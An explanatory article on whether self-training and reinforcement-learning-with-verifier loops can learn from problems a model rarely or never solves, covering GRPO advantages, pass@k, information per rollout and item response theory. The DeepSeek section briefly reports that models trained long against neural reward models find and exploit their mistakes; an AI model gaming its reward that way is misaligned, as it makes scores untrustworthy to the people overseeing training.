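# Do self-improvement loops learn only from problems the model sometimes solves?

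## How a model is trained on its own checked answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, some better than others. This variation makes it possible to train the model without anyone writing out worked solutions. The model answers a question several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and a training step adjusts the parameters to make answers like the right ones more probable. The adjusted model then answers the questions again. A self-training loop repeats this cycle of answering, checking and adjusting for as long as it helps.

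The loop needs some correct answers to train on. Researchers disagree about whether this requirement limits what a model can learn this way or only determines the order in which it learns things.

### Attempts, checks and pass rates

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at one problem, including the intermediate reasoning and the final answer. A verifier is the program that marks it. In mathematics, the usual verifier compares the final answer with a stored one. In programming, it runs the code against unit tests, which give the code set inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the result as 1 if the answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, so a nearly correct answer scores the same as nonsense.

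Verifiers differ in strictness. Answer matching ignores the reasoning, so a faulty argument that happens to end on the right number passes. Yue and colleagues consider lucky guesses a real problem in mathematics once there are hundreds of attempts, but a negligible one in programming, where code rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. Proof checkers are stricter still. Lean, the verifier used in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022), accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

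The pass rate, written p, is the probability that a single rollout solves a given problem. It depends on both the problem and the model, so it shifts as training changes the model. It can vary widely between problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, reports the model's pass rates on three short exercises: 0.9 on adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 on summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on decoding a string whose letters had been rotated in groups of three.

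A problem with a low pass rate may still yield to persistence, and pass@k measures how far. It is the probability that at least one of k rollouts solves the problem. A single rollout fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a p = 0.01 chance of solving a problem on each rollout, the chance that all k = 100 rollouts fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The model therefore has about a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once.

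The average pass@k over a whole test also shows how unevenly difficulty is spread across the problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in its test with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.288, a hundred samples each would have solved practically all of them. The actual figures imply that Codex nearly always solved some problems and had a pass rate close to zero on many others.

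The probability p can only be estimated from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, counted the correct ones, and computed the chance that k samples picked from those 200 would include a success. They did this because putting an observed success rate straight into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Training runs use far fewer samples. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that with eight rollouts per problem, the only possible observed success rates are 0/8, 1/8 and so on up to 8/8. A problem with p = 0.01 comes out at 0/8 about 92% of the time, and a problem with p = 0 always does, so eight rollouts will rarely distinguish the two. A claim that a model "never" solves a problem is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

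### Keeping the correct answers

The simpler family of self-training loops discards the model's wrong answers and trains it to imitate the right ones. Later work on language models usually cites the version in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They began with GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, and sets of questions that had known answers but no written reasoning. They placed about ten worked examples before each question so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer and discarded the rest. Then they fine-tuned the model on what they had kept, training it further so that it became more likely to produce similar text. The fine-tuned model went through the questions again, and the cycle continued until the scores stopped rising.

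In each round, Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-J rather than the latest version, because repeatedly training one model risked overfitting. Improvement between rounds therefore came from a better collection of solutions. The researchers also found that the model eventually stopped solving new problems in the basic loop, so they added a step that gives it the known answer as a hint.

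The idea is older than language models that reason in writing. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Their expert was a slow search program that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. Their apprentice was a neural network that learned to pick the expert's moves without any search. The trained apprentice then steered the expert's next search towards promising moves, so the expert played better and supplied better moves to imitate. A search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search unguided.

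Polu and colleagues applied expert iteration to mathematics. Their language model searched for a proof of each of some 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library, by trying many candidate steps. They added the proofs that Lean accepted to the training data and began the next round with a model fine-tuned on the enlarged set. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out theorems that the model proved in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

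STaR has no counterpart to the search used in Hex. Zelikman and colleagues compare their answer filter to the expert, but note that this expert is fixed. The filter can only select good solutions, so every good solution in the training data must first appear among the model's own samples, and most of the dispute over hard problems stems from this requirement.

Within that constraint, each round of training can produce more data for the next, at least for a while. Suppose a model gives one answer to each of 10,000 questions and has an average pass rate of 20%. It gains about 2,000 training examples. If training on them lifts the average to 40%, the next round yields about 4,000. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this feedback. Under its assumptions, the guaranteed performance rises from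 round to round and then levels off short of a perfect score. One assumption is that every question has a pass rate above zero, because a language model can in principle assign some probability to any reasonable text, including a correct solution. This is reasonable mathematically, but in practice a question with a pass rate of one in a trillion yields no more training examples than a question with a pass rate of zero.

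### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Loops of the other family use the wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned a high reward more probable and behaviour that earned a low reward less probable. For language models, the reward used to come mostly from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on how to train open models, replaced the reward model with a verifier and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

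The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company rewarded the model for correct final answers in mathematics, for code that passed its test cases, and for keeping to a set format. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because a model trained for a long time tends to find and exploit their mistakes. During training, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Loops of this kind raise scores, but pass@1 alone cannot show whether they enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

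The algorithm behind that run was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), had introduced. Its main rival, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of several rollouts on the same question as the yardstick. (The DeepSeekMath experiments still took their scores from a learned reward model, with 64 rollouts per question. The pairing with verifiers came later.) In outline, a training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero went like this:

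1. Take 32 questions.
2. Have the model produce 16 rollouts for each, 512 in all.
3. Score every rollout with the verifier.
4. Compare each score with the others on the same question, which gives the rollout's advantage.
5. Adjust the parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less probable, within limits that keep the model from lurching.

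DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such steps.

The advantage is the heart of the method. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on which standard deviation the programmer uses. Dividing by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared deviations gives +1.62 and −0.54, which are in the same ratio.

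Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a page of work that leads nowhere, that page is reinforced along with the rest. The advantage is also, in the words of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers", meaning the other attempts at the same problem. If six of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have earned only +0.58 and each failure −1.73. A right answer therefore carries three times as much weight on a problem the model solves a quarter of the time as on one it solves three quarters of the time. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this advantage collapse in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*.

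### Why the question bears on forecasts

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might progress from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it, treats this process as a possible route to an "explosive" transition. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that people use "self-improvement" both for training loops such as STaR and for systems that carry out AI research on their own. A model that trains on checked answers to a fixed list of questions, inside software that people wrote, is far from designing its successor. But *From AGI to ASI* lists improvement through data alongside improvement through better code and designs, and self-training loops are one way for a model to generate useful training data.

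Forecasts of an acceleration depend on whether gains in AI research productivity outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the tipping point where a small gain in AI research ability produces enough further productivity to do so. If a self-training loop can learn only from problems the model already sometimes solves, it will contribute less to these gains as those problems run out, and more computing power will not restore its contribution. A loop that keeps bringing new problems within the model's reach could go on contributing for much longer.

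Researchers interpret the evidence on this question differently. Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR makes a model quicker at finding solutions it could already have found with enough attempts, and that its starting ability sets the limit. Chen, Zheng and colleagues respond that some problems the starting model failed to solve in all 256 attempts become solvable during ordinary training, so the limit moves as the model improves. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) argue in *POPE* that a model needs outside help, such as the opening of a human-written solution, before it can start learning from the hardest problems. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* that a model can write its own easier practice problems and so make progress on hard ones it initially could not solve.

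## Where the training signal comes from and where it disappears

Researchers on every side of this dispute accept that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, because every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is therefore zero. The same happens when all the rollouts succeed. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing zero by zero.

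The parameters may still change during that step, because other problems in the batch can supply an update and some versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Verma (2026) warns in the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that such a penalty can keep the loss curve moving while the model learns nothing from the verifier.

### The chance of a mixed group

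GRPO gets an update only from a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, which leaves

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | Mixed group, G = 8 | Mixed group, G = 64 | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
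| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time also has only a 7.7% chance of giving a mixed group of eight. When p is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G times p, as Xia and colleagues note. In that range, a tenfold drop in the pass rate cuts the number of useful groups about tenfold, and no sharp threshold separates learnable problems from unlearnable ones.

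In a run of fixed length, though, the decline can have the same effect as a threshold. Chen, Zheng and colleagues went through their training problems about 20 times with eight rollouts each time, or about 160 attempts per problem. If a problem's pass rate stayed at 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 160 attempts would be about 15%. Most such problems would use as much computing power as the others and contribute nothing to training.

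*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. The collection records how often the open model Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update on an average visit. With groups of 64, 17% would still produce none. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula describes real rollouts well.

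Llama solved 7.2% of the Big-Math problems every time and 4.0% never. Bay and Yearick count both sets as giving no signal at any group size. This is slightly too strong, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail it 64 times in a row more than half the time. A loop can also run short of signal because the model succeeds, as the larger share of always-solved problems suggests. In a simulation of 6,000 problems, each with a single adjustable parameter, Bay and Yearick found that the share of unanimous groups rose towards 100% during training because more and more groups were entirely correct.

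Some training recipes discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and sample other problems in their place, a step that the GRPO variant DAPO calls dynamic sampling. This keeps each update full of usable groups but requires extra rollouts, and the discarded problems still provide no training signal.

### How strongly each method pushes on a hard problem

The common claim that "hard problems give no gradient" conflates a fact about probabilities, a design choice in the algorithm and a shortage of samples. A gradient is the direction of parameter change that would raise some quantity fastest, and its size indicates how much a training step changes the parameters.

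The fact about probabilities is easiest to see with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Here s is a single score for the model's tendency to solve the problem. A score of 0 gives a pass rate p of 0.5, and a score of about −4.6 gives p = 0.01. The slope of p against s is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. Raising s by 0.1 lifts the pass rate by about 0.025 when p = 0.5 but only by about 0.001 when p = 0.01. An algorithm that maximises the average pass rate, such as REINFORCE, therefore has a gradient with respect to s about 25 times larger on the problem with p = 0.5 than on the one with p = 0.01.

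The factor p(1 − p) still appears when the model is a language model with billions of parameters instead of one score. *DisCO* (2025) splits the training objective into a comparison between right and wrong answers and a weight that depends only on the pass rate p. The weight is p(1 − p) if the advantage is the reward minus the mean reward.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. For pass/fail rewards this is the square root of p(1 − p), so the weight changes from p(1 − p) to its square root. At p = 0.01 that makes the update ten times stronger. Bay and Yearick prove an exact version for a single group of G rollouts with k successes, in which the update is √(k(G − k)) / G times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct rollouts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The multiplier is 0.33 with one success in eight and reaches its maximum of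 0.5 with four in eight. A lone success in eight therefore gets two thirds of the maximum multiplier, so GRPO does not underweight rare successes much, although its groups seldom contain one.

A third option is to maximize the logarithm of p. The slope of log p is 1/p times the slope of p, so in the logistic picture the push becomes (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p. The push is close to its maximum on the hardest problems and shrinks only as the model masters them.

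| Pass rate p | Maximizing p: p(1 − p) | GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) | Maximizing log p: 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that familiar algorithms correspond to these columns. REINFORCE maximizes p. GRPO, with large groups, maximizes the arcsine of the square root of p. Averaging over only the correct answers, much as STaR does, comes close to maximizing log p. All three objectives increase with p, so a model that solved every problem would be optimal under each, but they value partial progress differently. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 is worth as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1 when the objective is log p, but only a hundredth as much when the objective is p.

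The table's last column seems to remove the difficulty, but it assumes that the gradient of log p is available. In practice a program has to estimate it from successful rollouts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what happens with a limited number of them. Its method, MaxRL, divides the total push from the successful rollouts by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. With T rollouts, the average push in the logistic picture is

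(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^T).

The first factor is the ideal push from the table, and the second is pass@T, the chance that at least one of the T rollouts succeeds. At p = 0.01 with eight rollouts, the ideal push is 0.99 but the product is about 0.08, because 92% of the groups contain no success to average.

GRPO has the same shortage. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of p = 0.05, a group of eight rollouts provides on average 54% of the push shown in the table. Reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts at that pass rate, compared with 11 at p = 0.5.

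A program that follows the gradient of log p without this loss must keep sampling until it gets a correct answer, which takes 1/p attempts on average, or 100 at p = 0.01 and a million at p = 0.000001. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, fine-tuning on correct answers cannot begin, and that "no sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint". Policy gradient is the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and GRPO.

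They also doubt that the choice of column matters much. They see no reason to prefer anything to plain p, and expect the best choice to vary by task. The MaxRL experiments suggest that the choice can matter a good deal when successes are rare but still occur. On a million computer-generated mazes, a small model trained with MaxRL and four rollouts per maze beat one trained with a REINFORCE variant and 128 rollouts. MaxRL with 16 rollouts beat GRPO with 128. On mathematics, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks with two Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models trained with MaxRL also solved a larger share of the training problems at least once.

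MaxRL's weighting gets more out of each success, but it makes no update on a problem when every rollout fails. The researchers therefore gave the maze model some supervised training first, so that its pass rate would not start at zero.

### How much a pass or a fail can tell the model

Another argument for the same limit counts information instead of gradients. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The result of a rollout with pass rate p carries on average

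H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5, the maximum, then 0.47 bits at p = 0.1, 0.08 at p = 0.01 and 0.011 at p = 0.001. At p = 0.01 a success would be worth 6.6 bits, because it would be a surprise, but it arrives once in a hundred attempts. Each of the other 99 results is worth about 0.015 bits. (The theory of testing uses a related measure, Fisher information, to choose questions for an exam.)

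In supervised learning, by contrast, the model sees the right answer, which conveys more information the less likely the model considered it. If the answer is a single word to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, seeing it conveys about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as a pass/fail mark on the model's own guess conveys on average. A model trained only on pass/fail marks that starts with a pass rate of one in a million must improve ten-thousandfold to reach p = 0.01, and until then it receives less than a tenth of a bit per attempt on average.

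Reinforcement learning provides less information per token as rollouts get longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, compares it with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The essay estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens gets one mark at the end, or less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a long software task might take a million tokens. The essay concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. It suggests that learning will become narrower as a result, with large gains on the tasks that developers train for and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

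The essay adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are more useful than others. The main reply to the argument rests on the last point. Much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as which of two synonyms a writer picked, is of little use for solving problems, while a verifier's mark is entirely about whether the model succeeded. If pretraining has already brought the model close to a skill, a small amount of relevant information may be enough for it to master that skill, even though the same amount could never teach it a language from scratch.

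An experiment by Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, shows how small that amount can be. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single competition problem, and its accuracy rose from about 1% to 80% in 50 steps of 512 rollouts each. The 25,600 marks from those rollouts carry at most 25,600 bits, about as much information as 8,500 tokens of pretraining text at 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model a lot with little information. But this model sometimes solved the problem before training, and the reply depends on that as much as the original argument does. Both imply that a verifier provides almost no training signal on the problems that are hardest for the model.

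### What a model can learn from failures alone

When the model solves a problem 1% of the time (p = 0.01), eight failures in a row carry only about 0.12 bits of information, since they make it slightly more likely that the model's usual approaches are wrong. GRPO uses none of it, because it compares each rollout only with others in the same group, and those all failed too.

An algorithm with a fixed baseline can keep the training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and the algorithm uses these rewards directly as advantages. A group of eight failures then has eight advantages of −1, and the update makes each sampled answer less probable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues use rewards of this kind and have tried training only on problems where every rollout failed.

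Lowering the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others. For example, a model might give the wrong answer A 60% of the time, the wrong answer B 39% of the time and the correct answer C 1% of the time. If an update halves A to 30%, and B and C share the freed probability in proportion to what they had, B rises to about 68% and C to only 1.75%, so most of the benefit goes to another mistake. Later updates can push B down too, and with only two wrong answers the process would soon end at C, but a long proof or program can go wrong in more ways than any training run could sample.

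If the pass rate p is exactly zero, the average update does not move the model towards a solution. Bay and Yearick use a standard result that, for any fixed baseline, the average update points in the direction that raises p. When p is zero and small parameter changes leave it at zero, that average is zero. Making one error less likely makes the others more likely, and over many samples these effects cancel. They do not cancel perfectly in a single step, so a step may spread the model's attempts more widely, and a wider spread might eventually include a correct solution by chance.

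The evidence on penalizing errors is consistent with this. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that training only on wrong answers matched PPO, and quotes the explanation that the probability taken from wrong answers moves to "plausible alternatives guided by the model's prior beliefs". It takes this as support for a general claim that errors are easier to list than correct answers, which seems doubtful for hard mathematics, where the possible errors are endless. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a narrower pattern, in which training on failures alone worked when the model was already strong in the subject, while training on successes alone did better when it was weak. A weak model has fewer good alternatives for the probability to move to.

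*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training only on failed rollouts kept the model's answers more varied, but that training scores improved more slowly or declined faster than when training only on successful ones. Using either kind alone damaged reasoning ability.

Penalizing a failed attempt also penalizes the correct steps in it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) made a single GRPO update on one question at a time, restarting from the same model each time, and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. Some correct answers became less probable or barely gained. The smallest gains tended to come on questions where the wrong answers were partly right. If a solution to a hard problem goes wrong only on its last page, a uniform penalty discourages all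 of it, including the correct work the model should build on.

### What happens in training runs

In Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not do the task at all, so every attempt in every group scored zero and GRPO had no successes to reinforce. Verma had also provided no easier problems for the model to learn from first. The model began to improve after Verma switched to an easier task and raised the difficulty gradually. Verma now samples some groups before launching a run and stops early if none of them contain both successes and failures.

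However, a model can still be learning when most of its training steps show zero reward. When Verma later trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, about 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The run looked so broken that Verma drafted the order to stop it. But the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was improving steadily through them.

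A success rate of zero sometimes results from the set-up rather than the model's ability. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout before it reached an answer. When the limit was raised to 1,024, only about 3% of rollouts were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. Qu and colleagues note that a short token limit can make an easy problem look unsolvable, so they allow rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens when deciding which problems count as hard.

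Even with many attempts per problem, a model can fail to solve much of its training set. Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the DAPO-MATH-17K training set with 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. It solved fewer than half of the problems. A problem with p = 0.1 would fail 32 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so most of the unsolved problems probably had lower pass rates than that. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on only 4% of the problems in Big-Math. The share of a training set that provides no signal depends heavily on how well its difficulty matches the model.

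The obvious remedy is to sample more. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1% takes 1,000 attempts on average to produce one success, but Chen, Gao and Wu estimate that a stable gradient may need 10,000 or more rollouts in a group. More are needed because an update based on a single lucky rollout also reinforces any irrelevant steps it contains. In their analysis, too few rollouts for a given learning rate (the size of each parameter change) can make a training step harmful on average.

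Giving harder problems more rollouts helped in one test on ten problems, which compared two ways of training with the same total number of rollouts. Using 80 rollouts for every problem did worse than using 40 for the easier problems and 160 for the harder ones, mostly because the fixed scheme failed on two hard problems. Ten problems are too few to measure the size of the benefit, but its direction agrees with the mixed-group formula.

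More sampling alone becomes impractical when the pass rate is low enough. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct originally failed all 4,096 attempts at the competition problem on which Chen, Gao and Wu later brought it to 80% accuracy. That many failures is consistent with any pass rate below about 1 in 1,400, including zero. They fine-tuned the model on 50 correct solutions from a larger model, QwQ-32B. It then solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts, so groups of 512 rollouts contained about seven successes each, enough for GRPO to work. The model learned more than a memorized answer, since after 80 further training steps on eight altered versions of the problem, its accuracy on those also exceeded 80%.

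The paper's larger experiment supports the same conclusion. On the combinatorics and probability problems from a standard mathematics test, a half-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% before training. It scored 20.8% after reinforcement learning without the supplied solutions, 23.2% after fine-tuning on the solutions without reinforcement learning, and 40.7% after the full method, which combined several solutions per problem with more rollouts.

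## What testing theory and active learning say about medium difficulty

Exam designers were using the expression p(1 − p), where p is a candidate's chance of answering a question correctly, long before anyone trained a language model on checked answers. They use it to find the questions that will reveal most about a candidate, and it is highest when the candidate has an even chance of answering correctly. Several research groups now choose training problems the same way, partly because of this theory and partly because of an old idea in education that people learn best from tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. But exam questions are meant to measure ability, while training problems are meant to improve it, and a problem can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

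### How an exam measures ability

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical theory of tests. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty, and puts both on the same scale. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. The pass rate is 73% when ability is one point above the difficulty and 5% when it is three points below. These rates come from the logistic curve in the previous section, with the score s written as ability minus difficulty. Separating the two lets us use a single estimate of ability to predict the result on every item of known difficulty, including items the test-taker has never seen.

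A two-parameter version adds a discrimination a for each item:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))).

If a is large, the curve is steep, and the item separates test-takers whose abilities differ only slightly. If a is zero, everyone has the same chance of answering correctly. Some items favour weaker test-takers, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) remove such items before testing language models.

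Fisher information measures how much one answer is expected to narrow the estimate of ability. The derivation is short:

1. Write x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a fail. The logarithm of the probability of the observed result is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p).
2. When ability rises, p rises at the rate a × p(1 − p). Substituting this, the slope of the logarithm with respect to ability simplifies to a(x − p).
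3. Fisher information is the variance of that slope. Since x has variance p(1 − p), the information is a²p(1 − p).

For a given a, this is largest at p = 0.5, where difficulty equals ability. An examiner who can already predict the result learns little from seeing it.

A computerized adaptive test uses the formula to choose each item. It starts from a rough estimate of ability and gives the item with the most Fisher information at that estimate. It then raises or lowers the estimate according to the answer and picks the next item. The standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information so far, and the test stops when this error is small enough. If a = 1, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 45 items when the pass rate on each is 0.5, 124 when it is 0.9, and over 1,100 when it is 0.01.

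Balkır and colleagues extended the method from pass/fail marks to scores between 0 and 1 and used it to rank language models on five text-generation benchmarks. With 2% of the items, their rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with the full-benchmark rankings, 0.13 higher than when they picked items at random. They first needed full results from other models to estimate how difficult each item was, and they calculate that the method makes up for this extra work after about 70 model evaluations.

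How informative a test item is depends on who is taking the test. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, note that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all score between 87% and 92% on a standard mathematics test, which barely separates them. On one of the paper's own proof-writing tasks, the same models score 35%, 49% and 94%. The paper also includes tasks that no model yet solves, to leave room for progress. An examiner can set such tasks aside until stronger models arrive, but that doesn't help someone who wants to train a model to solve them.

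### What lucky guesses do to hard problems

On a multiple-choice question, even a model that knows nothing sometimes passes. A three-parameter version of the theory allows for this with a guessing parameter c, the pass rate of a test-taker with almost no ability:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))).

The fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))) is now k, the chance of solving the item by skill, and the Fisher information becomes a²k²(1 − p)/p. The table shows the effect for four-option questions, with c = 0.25 and a = 1.

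| Chance of solving by skill | Pass rate p | p(1 − p) | Fisher information | Information without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.258 | 0.19 | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.22 | 0.021 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.07 | 0.066 | 0.09 |

In the top row, a model that can hardly ever solve the problem passes 26% of the time. About 96% of those successes are luck, so GRPO would mostly reinforce reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer. The result carries about a thirtieth of the information it would carry if guessing never worked. Someone choosing problems by pass rate would still consider this one moderately hard and good to train on, because p(1 − p) is three quarters of its maximum.

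Guessing also raises the most informative pass rate. Information peaks at p = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. This is 50% without guessing, 68% with four answer options and 81% with two.

Guessing is much less of a problem in open-ended mathematics. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to the answers of about a hundred language models on two benchmarks. They did this with and without the guessing parameter, and each time selected the more informative half of the items. On school mathematics with open answers, the two selections typically shared 92% of the items that appeared in either. On multiple-choice questions, the figure was 59%. Dhar and colleagues suggest that guessing rates on open-ended mathematics are close to zero.

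A model that makes many attempts can get a correct answer by luck, even if each guess is very unlikely to be right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, a 23% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A few correct answers on a very hard problem are therefore weak evidence that the model has any ability to solve it, unless someone also checks the reasoning.

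### Measuring ability and raising it

In the logistic model with a = 1, the Fisher information p(1 − p) is also the slope of the pass rate with respect to ability, and so the strength of the training push when an algorithm maximizes the average pass rate. They match because x − p in the derivation above is the reward minus the average reward, which REINFORCE uses as its advantage when it subtracts a baseline. If a small change in ability strongly affects the results, an examiner can easily detect the change, and a trainer can easily produce it by rewarding correct answers.

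The match disappears when the objective changes. In the ideal case, an algorithm that maximizes log p gives the most weight to the hardest problems, where Fisher information is close to zero. Problems the model solves half the time are therefore the best ones to train on only for some objectives.

Two groups have tried to prove that medium difficulty is best for training. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call p(1 − p) the "learnability" of a question. They prove, under some assumptions, that the improvement from a single small training step is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model. This rules out much improvement on questions the model almost always fails or almost always passes, but doesn't guarantee improvement on those in the middle. The published abstract's claim that the method "maximises the expected improvement of the model" therefore goes further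 than the theorem. The theorem also applies only to algorithms without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, the upper limit no longer depends on p, although the push on the model still weakens in proportion to √(p(1 − p)).

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) considers the distance between the current model and the best model that training could reach, given a penalty β for drifting from the starting point. It states that this distance is at least p(1 − p) / (2β²), where p is the model's success rate on a problem, which would favour problems with p = 0.5. But the inequality is only an approximation for large β. The paper's formula for the exact distance is log(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this gives 4.3, well below the stated minimum of 12.5. With the same β and p =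 0.1, it gives 6.7, so the distance is greater for the harder problem. Even a correct bound would show only how much the model could learn from a problem, not whether it has a practical way to learn it.

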